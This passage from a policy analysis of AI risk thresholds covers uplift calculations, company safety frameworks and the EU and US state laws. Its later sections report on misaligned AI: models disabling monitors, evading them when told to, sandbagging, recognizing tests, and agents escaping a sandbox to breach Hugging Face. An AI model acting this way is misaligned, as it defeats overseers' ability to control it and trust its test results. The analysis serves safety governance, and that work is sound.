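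The reviewers also became less certain with each step. Their ranges spanned roughly a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. A regulator can therefore derive a less uncertain capability threshold by stating the risk limit as a probability of an epidemic than by stating it in deaths, although the purpose of the limit is to prevent deaths.

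### Two thresholds in sequence

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to use different thresholds together as an open question. Four months later, its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described a sequence that companies typically use. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies abilities that, without further safeguards, could allow extreme harm. Once a model crosses it, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the company may continue with safeguards in place. To apply this second threshold, the company considers the model's capabilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work, and how resilient society is.

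A capability test cannot show whether safeguards are good enough, and the sequence makes up for this. But a company can write both thresholds without setting a risk limit. Amazon, for instance, asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". In the worked example with 20 attempts, the risk limit requires safeguards that stop 75% of attackers. A company guided only by the word "appropriately" could settle for safeguards that stop 50%, which would leave the added risk at twice the limit.

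### Paired indicators and risk tiers

Campos and colleagues proposed a more exact arrangement in 2025. They pair an indicator of risk with an indicator of how well the safeguards work, so that each level of danger requires a stated level of protection. The worked example, with 20 attempts per year, would give these pairs:

| Uplift found in tests | Attackers that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | None |
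| 3-fold | 50% |
| 5-fold | 75% |
| 11-fold | 90% |
| 21-fold | 95% |

A company can measure the two columns separately, by running a trial for uplift and hiring people to attack the safeguards. It can also work out how effective its next model's safeguards must be. If uplift rises from fivefold to 21-fold, the share of attackers who can be allowed to get through falls from 25% to 5%, so safeguards that were good enough last year may no longer be adequate, even if they work as well as before.

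The pairs make the company's decision clearer, but they still depend on the unobserved number of attempts. If there were 200 attempts instead of 20, a threefold uplift would require safeguards that stop 95% of attackers.

In 2025, Caputo and colleagues proposed sorting AI risks into tiers, which let duties increase gradually. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses tiers. Koessler and colleagues describe an older example, British nuclear regulation. Under it, an annual risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the usual practice is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

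In the worked example, a regulator might set the upper limit at 0.01 added successes per year and the lower limit at 0.001. The model with fivefold uplift would start in the top tier. Safeguards that stop 75% of attackers would bring it down to the middle tier, and safeguards that stop 97.5% would bring it down to the bottom tier. The company could release the model in the middle tier but would have to keep improving its safeguards until the cost of further improvement was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

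Tiers work well with uncertain estimates if neighboring tiers impose similar duties, because an error near a boundary then does little damage. They help much less if the top tier is a ban.

### A risk estimate as a second check

A model can stay below every capability threshold and still exceed the risk limit. In the worked example, suppose a cheap and popular model raises success by only half, so it doesn't reach the twofold threshold. But because it makes attacks look easier, the number of attempts rises from 20 to 60. The expected number of successes is then

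60 × 0.00075 = 0.045

The model has added 0.035, three and a half times the limit, and the capability trigger never applied.

Koessler and colleagues see a use for direct risk estimates where a capability threshold doesn't cover a danger or has become outdated. They wouldn't let an estimate block a release automatically, because the estimates are so unreliable. If an estimate is high, the company could instead have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or run more tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

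This seems a sensible use of a weak measurement, provided the company has to make the estimate even when no capability trigger applies. Otherwise it would have no estimate in the cases the second check is meant to catch. A low estimate shouldn't cancel a capability trigger, because the company would then have a strong incentive to make its estimates low.

### False precision

A threshold derived from a formula can look much more exact than it is. The top of Righetti's range for the risk with AI assistance is about 87 times the bottom, and reporting only the central estimate hides this. The choice of experts also affects the result. Before the laboratory trial, the median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) predicted 16%. Both predictions were far too high, but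 a derivation based on the virologists' views would have started from a much higher estimate of novices' success.

A capability threshold set without a derivation is no more certain than a derived one. Someone who intuitively sets the threshold at a doubling of the success rate, and who would accept 0.01 added successes per year, is implicitly assuming 20 attempts per year at the same odds. Deriving the threshold makes that assumption explicit, so critics can dispute it.

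The objection is a good reason to derive several thresholds instead of one. In the worked example, low, middle and high guesses about attempts give thresholds of 11-fold, twofold and 1.1-fold uplift. A model with 15-fold uplift exceeds all three, so nobody who accepts the limit and the other inputs can reasonably oppose safeguards. A model with 1.5-fold uplift exceeds only the strictest, which might justify more testing and inexpensive safeguards but not a halt. The regulator still has to decide how cautious to be, but having several thresholds lets readers see that decision.

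### Thresholds that go stale

A derived threshold is correct only while the estimates behind it are accurate. If screening of DNA orders cut each group's chance of success from 0.0005 to 0.0001, the same risk limit would allow a sixfold uplift. A company that kept the twofold threshold would add safeguards that the limit no longer required.

The opposite error, measuring the doubling against whatever tools attackers already have, is more dangerous. It leads to the ratchet described earlier, with each doubling adding more risk than the last. Once a rival's model has raised the chance of success to 0.001, a new model that doubles it adds 0.02 successes per year, twice the original limit, and the next doubling adds 0.04.

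The company could avoid this by stating the threshold as a fixed level, such as a 0.001 chance of success for these attackers. The company would still need to revise that level if the number of attempts changed, because a 0.001 chance matters far more with 200 attackers than with 20.

### Derivations that nobody publishes

If a developer doesn't publish how it derived a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the threshold carefully or for convenience. Anthropic's fivefold cut-off for the Claude Opus 4 trial is one example.

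Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because a detailed risk model can show an attacker which obstacles matter most. For this reason, Righetti left out sensitive details about which viruses might start an epidemic and offered to share more with some decision-makers. But he published every parameter with its estimated value and put the model online, where readers can change the inputs and see the effect. A company could be as open about its own thresholds, although company staff in the 2024 survey were less supportive of outside scrutiny than other respondents.

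Governments could supply the inputs that companies know least about. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the risk limit, and intelligence agencies have the best information on how many groups are trying to carry out attacks. If that number must stay secret, a regulator could publish only the resulting capability threshold and let reviewers with security clearance check the calculation. This would also stop a company from choosing the most influential input itself.

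### What should force a recalibration

The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies can review their thresholds periodically. A fixed schedule is a useful minimum, but it would have been too slow for the virology test, which a model passed years before most forecasters expected. Certain events should therefore trigger an immediate review.

The simplest way to choose these events is to state the range of each input that keeps the threshold acceptable. In the worked example, a regulator might tolerate a true threshold between 1.5-fold and threefold. Those limits correspond to 40 and 10 attempts per year, respectively, so evidence that the number of attempts lies outside that range would require a new derivation.

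Such evidence can be indirect. If there are 20 attempts per year and the police expect to uncover a fifth of them, they should find about four. The chance of finding 11 or more would be only about 0.3%, so if they found 11, at least one of these assumptions would almost certainly be wrong. There might be more attempts than the analyst assumed, or the police might have become better at finding them, and reviewers would have to work out which.

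Other inputs need similar tests. A review should follow if hired attackers get past the safeguards more often than the derivation allows, if a screening law takes effect or lapses, or if somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. A review should also follow if a model reaches a capability much earlier than forecast, because the analyst's understanding of AI progress was wrong.

A forced review doesn't have to change the threshold. When Parry and colleagues told forecasters the result of the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, although the result had surprised most of them. They may have been right to move so little, because a trial of novices doesn't measure how many attackers there are. If a review loosens the threshold, the change should apply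 only to models whose training starts afterward, as suggested earlier for any looser limit.

Recalibrating a capability threshold doesn't help if the harm doesn't depend on the measured ability, as with the weak but widely used model discussed earlier. It also doesn't help if an uplift large enough to exceed the limit is still too small for any practical trial to detect. In the second case, the developer should apply safeguards once it can no longer rule out that the model helps attackers, and the regulator should stop claiming that a test can show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

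## Which triggers AI laws use

Lawmakers in Europe and three US states require some safeguards, but none of their main AI laws uses a numerical risk limit as a trigger. These laws mostly select developers by training compute and revenue, then require them to set their own thresholds.

| Duty | What sets it off | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator, assess and reduce systemic risks | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 training operations | EU |
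| Publish a transparency report | Release of a new or substantially changed model trained with more than 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same compute, plus yearly revenue above $500 million | California, New York, Illinois |
| Apply the safeguards in that framework | The developer's own capability thresholds | California, New York, Illinois |
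| Report a safety incident | One of four kinds of event | California, New York, Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor | The calendar, once a developer passes the compute and revenue limits | Illinois |

California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will phase its duties in during 2027 and 2028.

### The EU's capability test

Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses a capability trigger. Stricter rules apply to a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold. The Commission's criteria include benchmark results and the number of users, so it could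 designate a weak but very popular model that a test for dangerous abilities would miss.

Because the definition is relative, a model that led the field in 2024 may no longer have "high-impact" capabilities in 2026, even though it is just as useful to an attacker. The fixed compute figure partly corrects this by keeping the model subject to the rules unless the provider rebuts the presumption.

According to GovAI, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the relevant provisions of the AI Act concrete. Companies that sign the code must define tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do, and may also use other measures, such as risk estimates. They set the boundaries between tiers themselves.

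### Compute and revenue in the state laws

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train would cross the threshold after another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

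The heavier duties also depend on revenue, which is easy to check but has little to do with danger. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 commentary on federal legislation, describes an "Ilya loophole" in an earlier federal draft, under which a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue would have had no duties. The state laws have a smaller gap, since such a laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework.

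New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as models distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law dropped both the cost test and the coverage of distilled models. A distilled model can inherit much of a larger model's ability with far less computation, so the amended law may not cover some capable models.

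A fixed compute limit will also cover more models each year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. One reason to raise the limit is that many of these models will be well behind the frontier, though better algorithms will also make models below the limit more capable, which is a reason to lower it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can't change the definitions itself, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's figure.

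### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The definition states a severity, as a risk threshold does, but "material" isn't a probability and the definition sets no time period. It determines which dangers developers' frameworks must address, but it doesn't forbid anything.

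The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition would apparently exclude the risk of a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage if a criminal closely directed the model. A hundred separate incidents that killed 40 people each, 4,000 in total, wouldn't count either.

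The definition sets a better baseline than many company frameworks. It excludes information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too, which removes one cause of the ratchet described earlier.

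### Incidents as triggers

An incident trigger requires no forecast, but it usually applies only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights, if either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

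California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how much the harm conditions exclude. It caused no known injuries, so deception of the developer would have been the only likely ground for a mandatory report under California's definition. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, would drop the injury requirement for loss of control and for access to weights. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads the bill as requiring a report whenever a model breaks out of its testing environment. This seems a better trigger, since reporting takes little effort and near misses are among the few observations that can improve a risk estimate.

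### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York first tried to regulate risk directly. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited deployment that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons or from a model acting autonomously.

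Neither standard gave a probability. US negligence law offers one way to interpret "unreasonable", in a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, leaving it out is unreasonable once the probability exceeds 5%. But a developer whose estimate ran from 0.15% to 13%, as Righetti's did for one biological capability, could argue either side in good faith.

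A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the meaning of "unreasonable risk" was left for regulation or litigation to settle. Courts have given "reasonable care" a workable meaning in other fields by deciding many cases. But catastrophes are rare, so judges would have few cases to learn from, and the first ruling might come only after a disaster.

The other difficulty was that the clause demanded more than disclosure. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson calls duties to prevent unreasonable risk "fundamentally different" from duties to describe it. A company can publish a poor risk assessment and still release its model, whereas New York's original clause could have blocked the release. But the bill counted only harms that were a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities,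 according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his main stated objection was to its scope. He argued that the bill selected models by size and cost, ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, still selects models by compute but does not ban unreasonable risk, which suggests that a crude trigger is easier to accept when the duties attached to it are light.

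New York made a similar change in March 2026. Hochul had signed the original act on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment replaced the ban with California's framework and reporting duties. The definition is no longer used to block releases, although the amendment lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

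Part of the risk standard remains. SB 53 states that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so people harmed by a model may still be able to sue for negligence. A court would then consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, but only after the harm had occurred.

### Audits required by law

Illinois' SB 315 passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It is the only one of the three state laws that requires an independent audit. Large developers need one every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls.

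The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see unredacted documents. It bars developers from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. An audit can provide one, since it could reveal that a company skipped a promised test or miscounted the results, as Anthropic did in the staff survey that METR reviewed. But an auditor who checks compliance has no mandate to judge whether the threshold was sensible. If a framework requires safeguards only at a fivefold uplift, a company that properly measures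 a 2.5-fold uplift passes the audit, even if nobody can explain why the threshold is fivefold.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose that date to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. New York also dropped an audit clause. Cooley lists the removal among the March 2026 changes, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it to an earlier amendment.

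### Separate documents for compliance

Companies have begun to separate their voluntary commitments from their legal obligations. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how the company meets California's law and the EU code. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks and says it includes practices beyond current legal requirements. The new document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

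One reason for a separate document is that the laws and the voluntary policies define severe harm differently. An attack that killed 200 people would far exceed California's threshold of 50 but not reach the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a company can't simply submit its voluntary thresholds to the state.

The separation also affects which promises a state can enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to comply with its own framework. If a company's promise to pause appears only in its voluntary policy, breaking that promise probably wouldn't violate this rule, although a misleading public statement about it might. A company may be more willing to make ambitious promises if they carry no legal risk. But the public has to compare two documents to learn which promises are binding.

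### Federal proposals

Congress hadn't passed a comparable law by the end of November 2026. The proposed FRONTIER Act uses the same compute limit of 10^26 but would base its heavier duties on spending as well as revenue, which would cover well-funded laboratories that sell little. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

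This is a direct risk trigger, but a developer wouldn't have to guess beforehand whether it applied, because a government official would make the finding in writing and the developer could contest it at a hearing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that provisional orders would last 45 days and final orders 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The weakness is that the official might not learn of the danger, because only the outside verifiers of roughly five top-tier companies would have to refer such risks to the government.

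The bill is still changing. As introduced, it would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a November outline from the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, would leave more protective state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

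A rival bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is closer to a capability red line. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Current models arguably already have the first two abilities, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on whether a model had to meet every criterion.

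### Measurable entry, private judgment

Legislators have written the quantities that outsiders can check, such as compute, revenue and injuries, into law. They have left the hardest questions, such as which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards are adequate, to each developer's framework. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* infers that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show they have considered the risks.

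This lets developers know early whether the law covers them, and allows thresholds to change with the science without a new statute. It also makes some promises harder to ignore. A framework with no capability thresholds, like those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, would probably no longer satisfy the law for a large developer in California.

A developer can comply with the law while adding few safeguards if it sets a high threshold. Promising more exposes it to more penalties. A developer can also loosen a threshold and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it. A maximum fine of $1 million won't deter a company from skipping safeguards that cost $50 million, so most of the incentive to add them has to come from the threat of lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

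Legislators could reduce these problems without setting every threshold themselves. They could require each developer to state the attacker, task and baseline that its threshold assumes, explain how it chose the limit, and apply any looser limit only to models whose training starts after the change. New York may not need a new statute for the first two requirements, because its Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting and publication rules under the amended act.

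## Triggers for the risk of misaligned AI

A threshold that specifies an attacker, a task and a baseline suits misuse, where a person decides to do harm and the model helps. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions and may do harm that nobody asked for. In that case there is no attacker to describe, and the number of attempts at harm depends on the model and on how much work people give it.

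### What a test of ability leaves out

The expected-harm formula for misuse starts with the number of attempts. For a misaligned model, that number splits into two terms:

expected harm = opportunities × propensity × probability of success × harm per success

An opportunity is a task in which the model could do harm. Propensity here means the share of opportunities in which the model attempts something harmful. Opportunities increase as people hand the model more work (reliance) and let it reach more systems and data (access). Greater ability mostly raises the last two terms.

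A model can be more capable than its predecessor yet have a lower propensity to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra and its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last step of 54,218 coding tasks in a simulation. The tasks came from OpenAI staff's past work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

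At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 1,350 flags with Sol and 630 with Astra. If staff gave Astra three million tasks because it was so much better, it would produce about 1,900 flags. A capability threshold would reflect Astra's greater skill, but not its lower propensity or staff's heavier reliance on it.

Safeguards against misalignment can also be needed earlier than safeguards against misuse. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, so a developer can usually wait until just before release to test for misuse. But a misaligned model can do harm during training, testing or use by the developer's own staff. OpenAI acknowledged this in September 2026, writing that its protections against unauthorized actions had to cover internal development as well as release. Even a capability test creates opportunities for harm, because testers have to give a model something to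 attack to find out whether it can attack computers.

### How well testers can measure propensity

A model's propensity for misaligned behavior depends heavily on the situation. OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard or impossible cyber tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult cyber tests in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. OpenAI reports that in these tests Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

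Under a rule that allowed harmful attempts in at most 1% of runs, Astra would therefore fail only if the testers did not mention the internet. The ranking of models can also change. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, but the institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated attacks of this kind, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A propensity threshold has to specify the test situations as carefully as a misuse threshold specifies the attacker.

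Rare behavior is a harder problem. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it in the 54,218 tasks. With no such actions recorded, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ 54,218, or 1 in 18,000. At that limit, a million tasks would still include about 55 such actions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 framework, argues that a model that takes catastrophic actions only rarely could pass every test and take one later.

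This calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which is doubtful if it can tell them apart. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that Astra recognized tests substantially more often than Sol did.

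Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it treats as real and in none that it recognizes as tests. Its measured rate of misbehavior would be 0.9% if it recognized a tenth of the tests, but only 0.1% if it recognized nine tenths. So Astra's recognition rate of 9.6% would lower an average only slightly. The distortion would be much worse if the tests it recognized were mostly those with the most dangerous temptations, which also tend to be the least realistic.

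OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison, but the check would miss any task in which a model recognized a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

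A model can also behave worse if it takes its environment for a simulation, because it may be careless about damage that turns out to be real. The UK institute couldn't tell how far this explained Astra's simulated attacks. The answer may not matter much for safety, since in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their assignments.

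Capability thresholds are also vulnerable, because a model can score low by deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra tends to underperform unprompted, but a developer can no longer treat a low score from such a model as proof that it lacks the capability being tested.

In its September training guidelines, OpenAI suggests a trigger based on the quality of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognize tests and set "blocking thresholds" for that rate. This is a good idea, but a developer could meet the threshold either by making its tests more realistic or by training the model to stop mentioning that it recognizes them, which would only hide the problem.

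### What company frameworks use as triggers

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework bases its misalignment triggers on two levels of ability in "instrumental reasoning". At the first level, a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that, without added safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The planned safeguard is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the second level, the company can't rule this out even with that monitoring, and it left the response to future research.

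The phrase "can't rule out" is useful here because doubt counts in favor of adding safeguards. But two equally stealthy models would be at the same level even if one company used its model to answer customers' questions and the other used its model to write the code that trains the model's successor.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, has three tiers for loss of control. The tiers combine autonomy with the ability to deceive and to take unauthorized action, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. In the middle tier, a model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably" evade detection across several kinds of test. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when OpenAI told it to, so its tier may depend on how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so "reliably".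 At the top tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. Nobody could tell from the monitors' ordinary output that a model had reached this tier, because a model that evaded them would look the same as an obedient one.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework triggers safeguards against misalignment less directly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that cybersecurity was the only category in which a High capability clearly triggered these safeguards, and then probably only for large-scale internal use. According to its footnotes, however, another passage in the framework might extend the duty to any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in some other category.

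If the critique is right, the trigger is too narrow, because a model that writes a company's training code could sabotage it without breaking into anything. High capability in AI self-improvement would be a better sign of that danger, but in the 2025 framework it triggers only security controls. Another objection in the critique is that OpenAI never says how much assurance its safeguards must provide. They have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could describe an adequate standard for any model.

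Anthropic's threshold comes closest to the expected-harm formula. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where a model could influence both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

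Reliance and access are easier to observe than stealth. A company can count the systems its agents may change without human review, or measure the share of its research they lead. That share can grow greatly within months, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. But the policy sets no figure for reliance or access, and "plausible" is as open to interpretation as "significantly" is in the weapons thresholds.

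Whether the threshold applies makes little difference to Anthropic's own commitments. Once it applies, the company promises to describe its models' abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes anyway. Its recommendation to the industry is more demanding. Under it, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but gives no guarantee, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

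### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had already made such arguments in the sabotage risk reports it promised for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. "More capable than a named model" is still a capability trigger, but staff can apply it by comparing two models they have. OpenAI now has a similar rule, which requires its new monitoring in all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

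A 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on the claims that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and that it probably lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage reliably without detection. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with both conclusions but disputed parts of the reasoning.

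The claim about skill weakens as models become more capable. The claim about goals can still hold, but it depends on behavioral tests, which newer models more often recognize as tests. Anthropic's policy accounts for this. An early case may rely mostly on what the model can't do, while a later one will need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about propensity.

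This suggests another possible trigger, the point at which a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm. This is a capability trigger with the burden of proof reversed, because the developer must show that its model is too weak, and the heavier duties apply if tests are inconclusive. Like other triggers that depend on ruling out an ability, it will apply early and to many harmless models, which seems acceptable for monitoring and access controls.

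Anthropic also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments. Analysts would then have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence about itself. An outside reviewer who reads only the finished argument couldn't detect such tampering, which is a further reason to give reviewers the raw records.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a useful test of the different triggers.

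OpenAI's capability trigger had been in effect since February, when the company began treating its models as High in cybersecurity. But its monitoring concentrated on coding agents used by staff and on frontier training runs, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. It didn't cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A trigger can apply on time and still fail to prevent harm if the safeguards it requires don't cover the dangerous activity.

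This evaluation alone would probably not have met a trigger like Anthropic's. Nobody relied on the agents' work, and their sandbox was supposed to limit their access, but they gained more by escaping it. For a model with strong cyber skills, access therefore has to mean what the model could reach if a barrier failed.

After the High rating in February, it would have been very hard to argue that the agents were too weak to do harm, so that trigger would have applied about five months before the breach. OpenAI would then have needed another reason to believe the evaluation was safe, such as tested containment or live monitoring.

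A trigger based on behavior would have applied much later but still in time. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the monitoring system it built afterward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which would have left more than 29 hours before the breach. However, the replay was a favorable test because the engineers knew what had happened when they designed the system.

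The incident itself triggered OpenAI's response. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It next paused training, as described earlier, and restarted the largest planned run only on 28 August. The 2025 framework ties its halt to the Critical capability level, so OpenAI had to work out these measures after the damage had occurred.

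### The September escape

The new monitoring was soon tested when, on 20 September, a research model in training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, the run ended about two hours late. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the company has since built a control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This removes the technical delay, but someone still has to give the instruction.

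An escape that did little harm led to a long and expensive pause. OpenAI couldn't respond this way to every sign of misbehavior. A rule that halted all training after each serious flag would apply about 630 times per million tasks at Astra's rate in the coding simulation. A behavioral trigger therefore needs levels, such as pausing one run after a single serious alert and ordering a wider halt after an escape.

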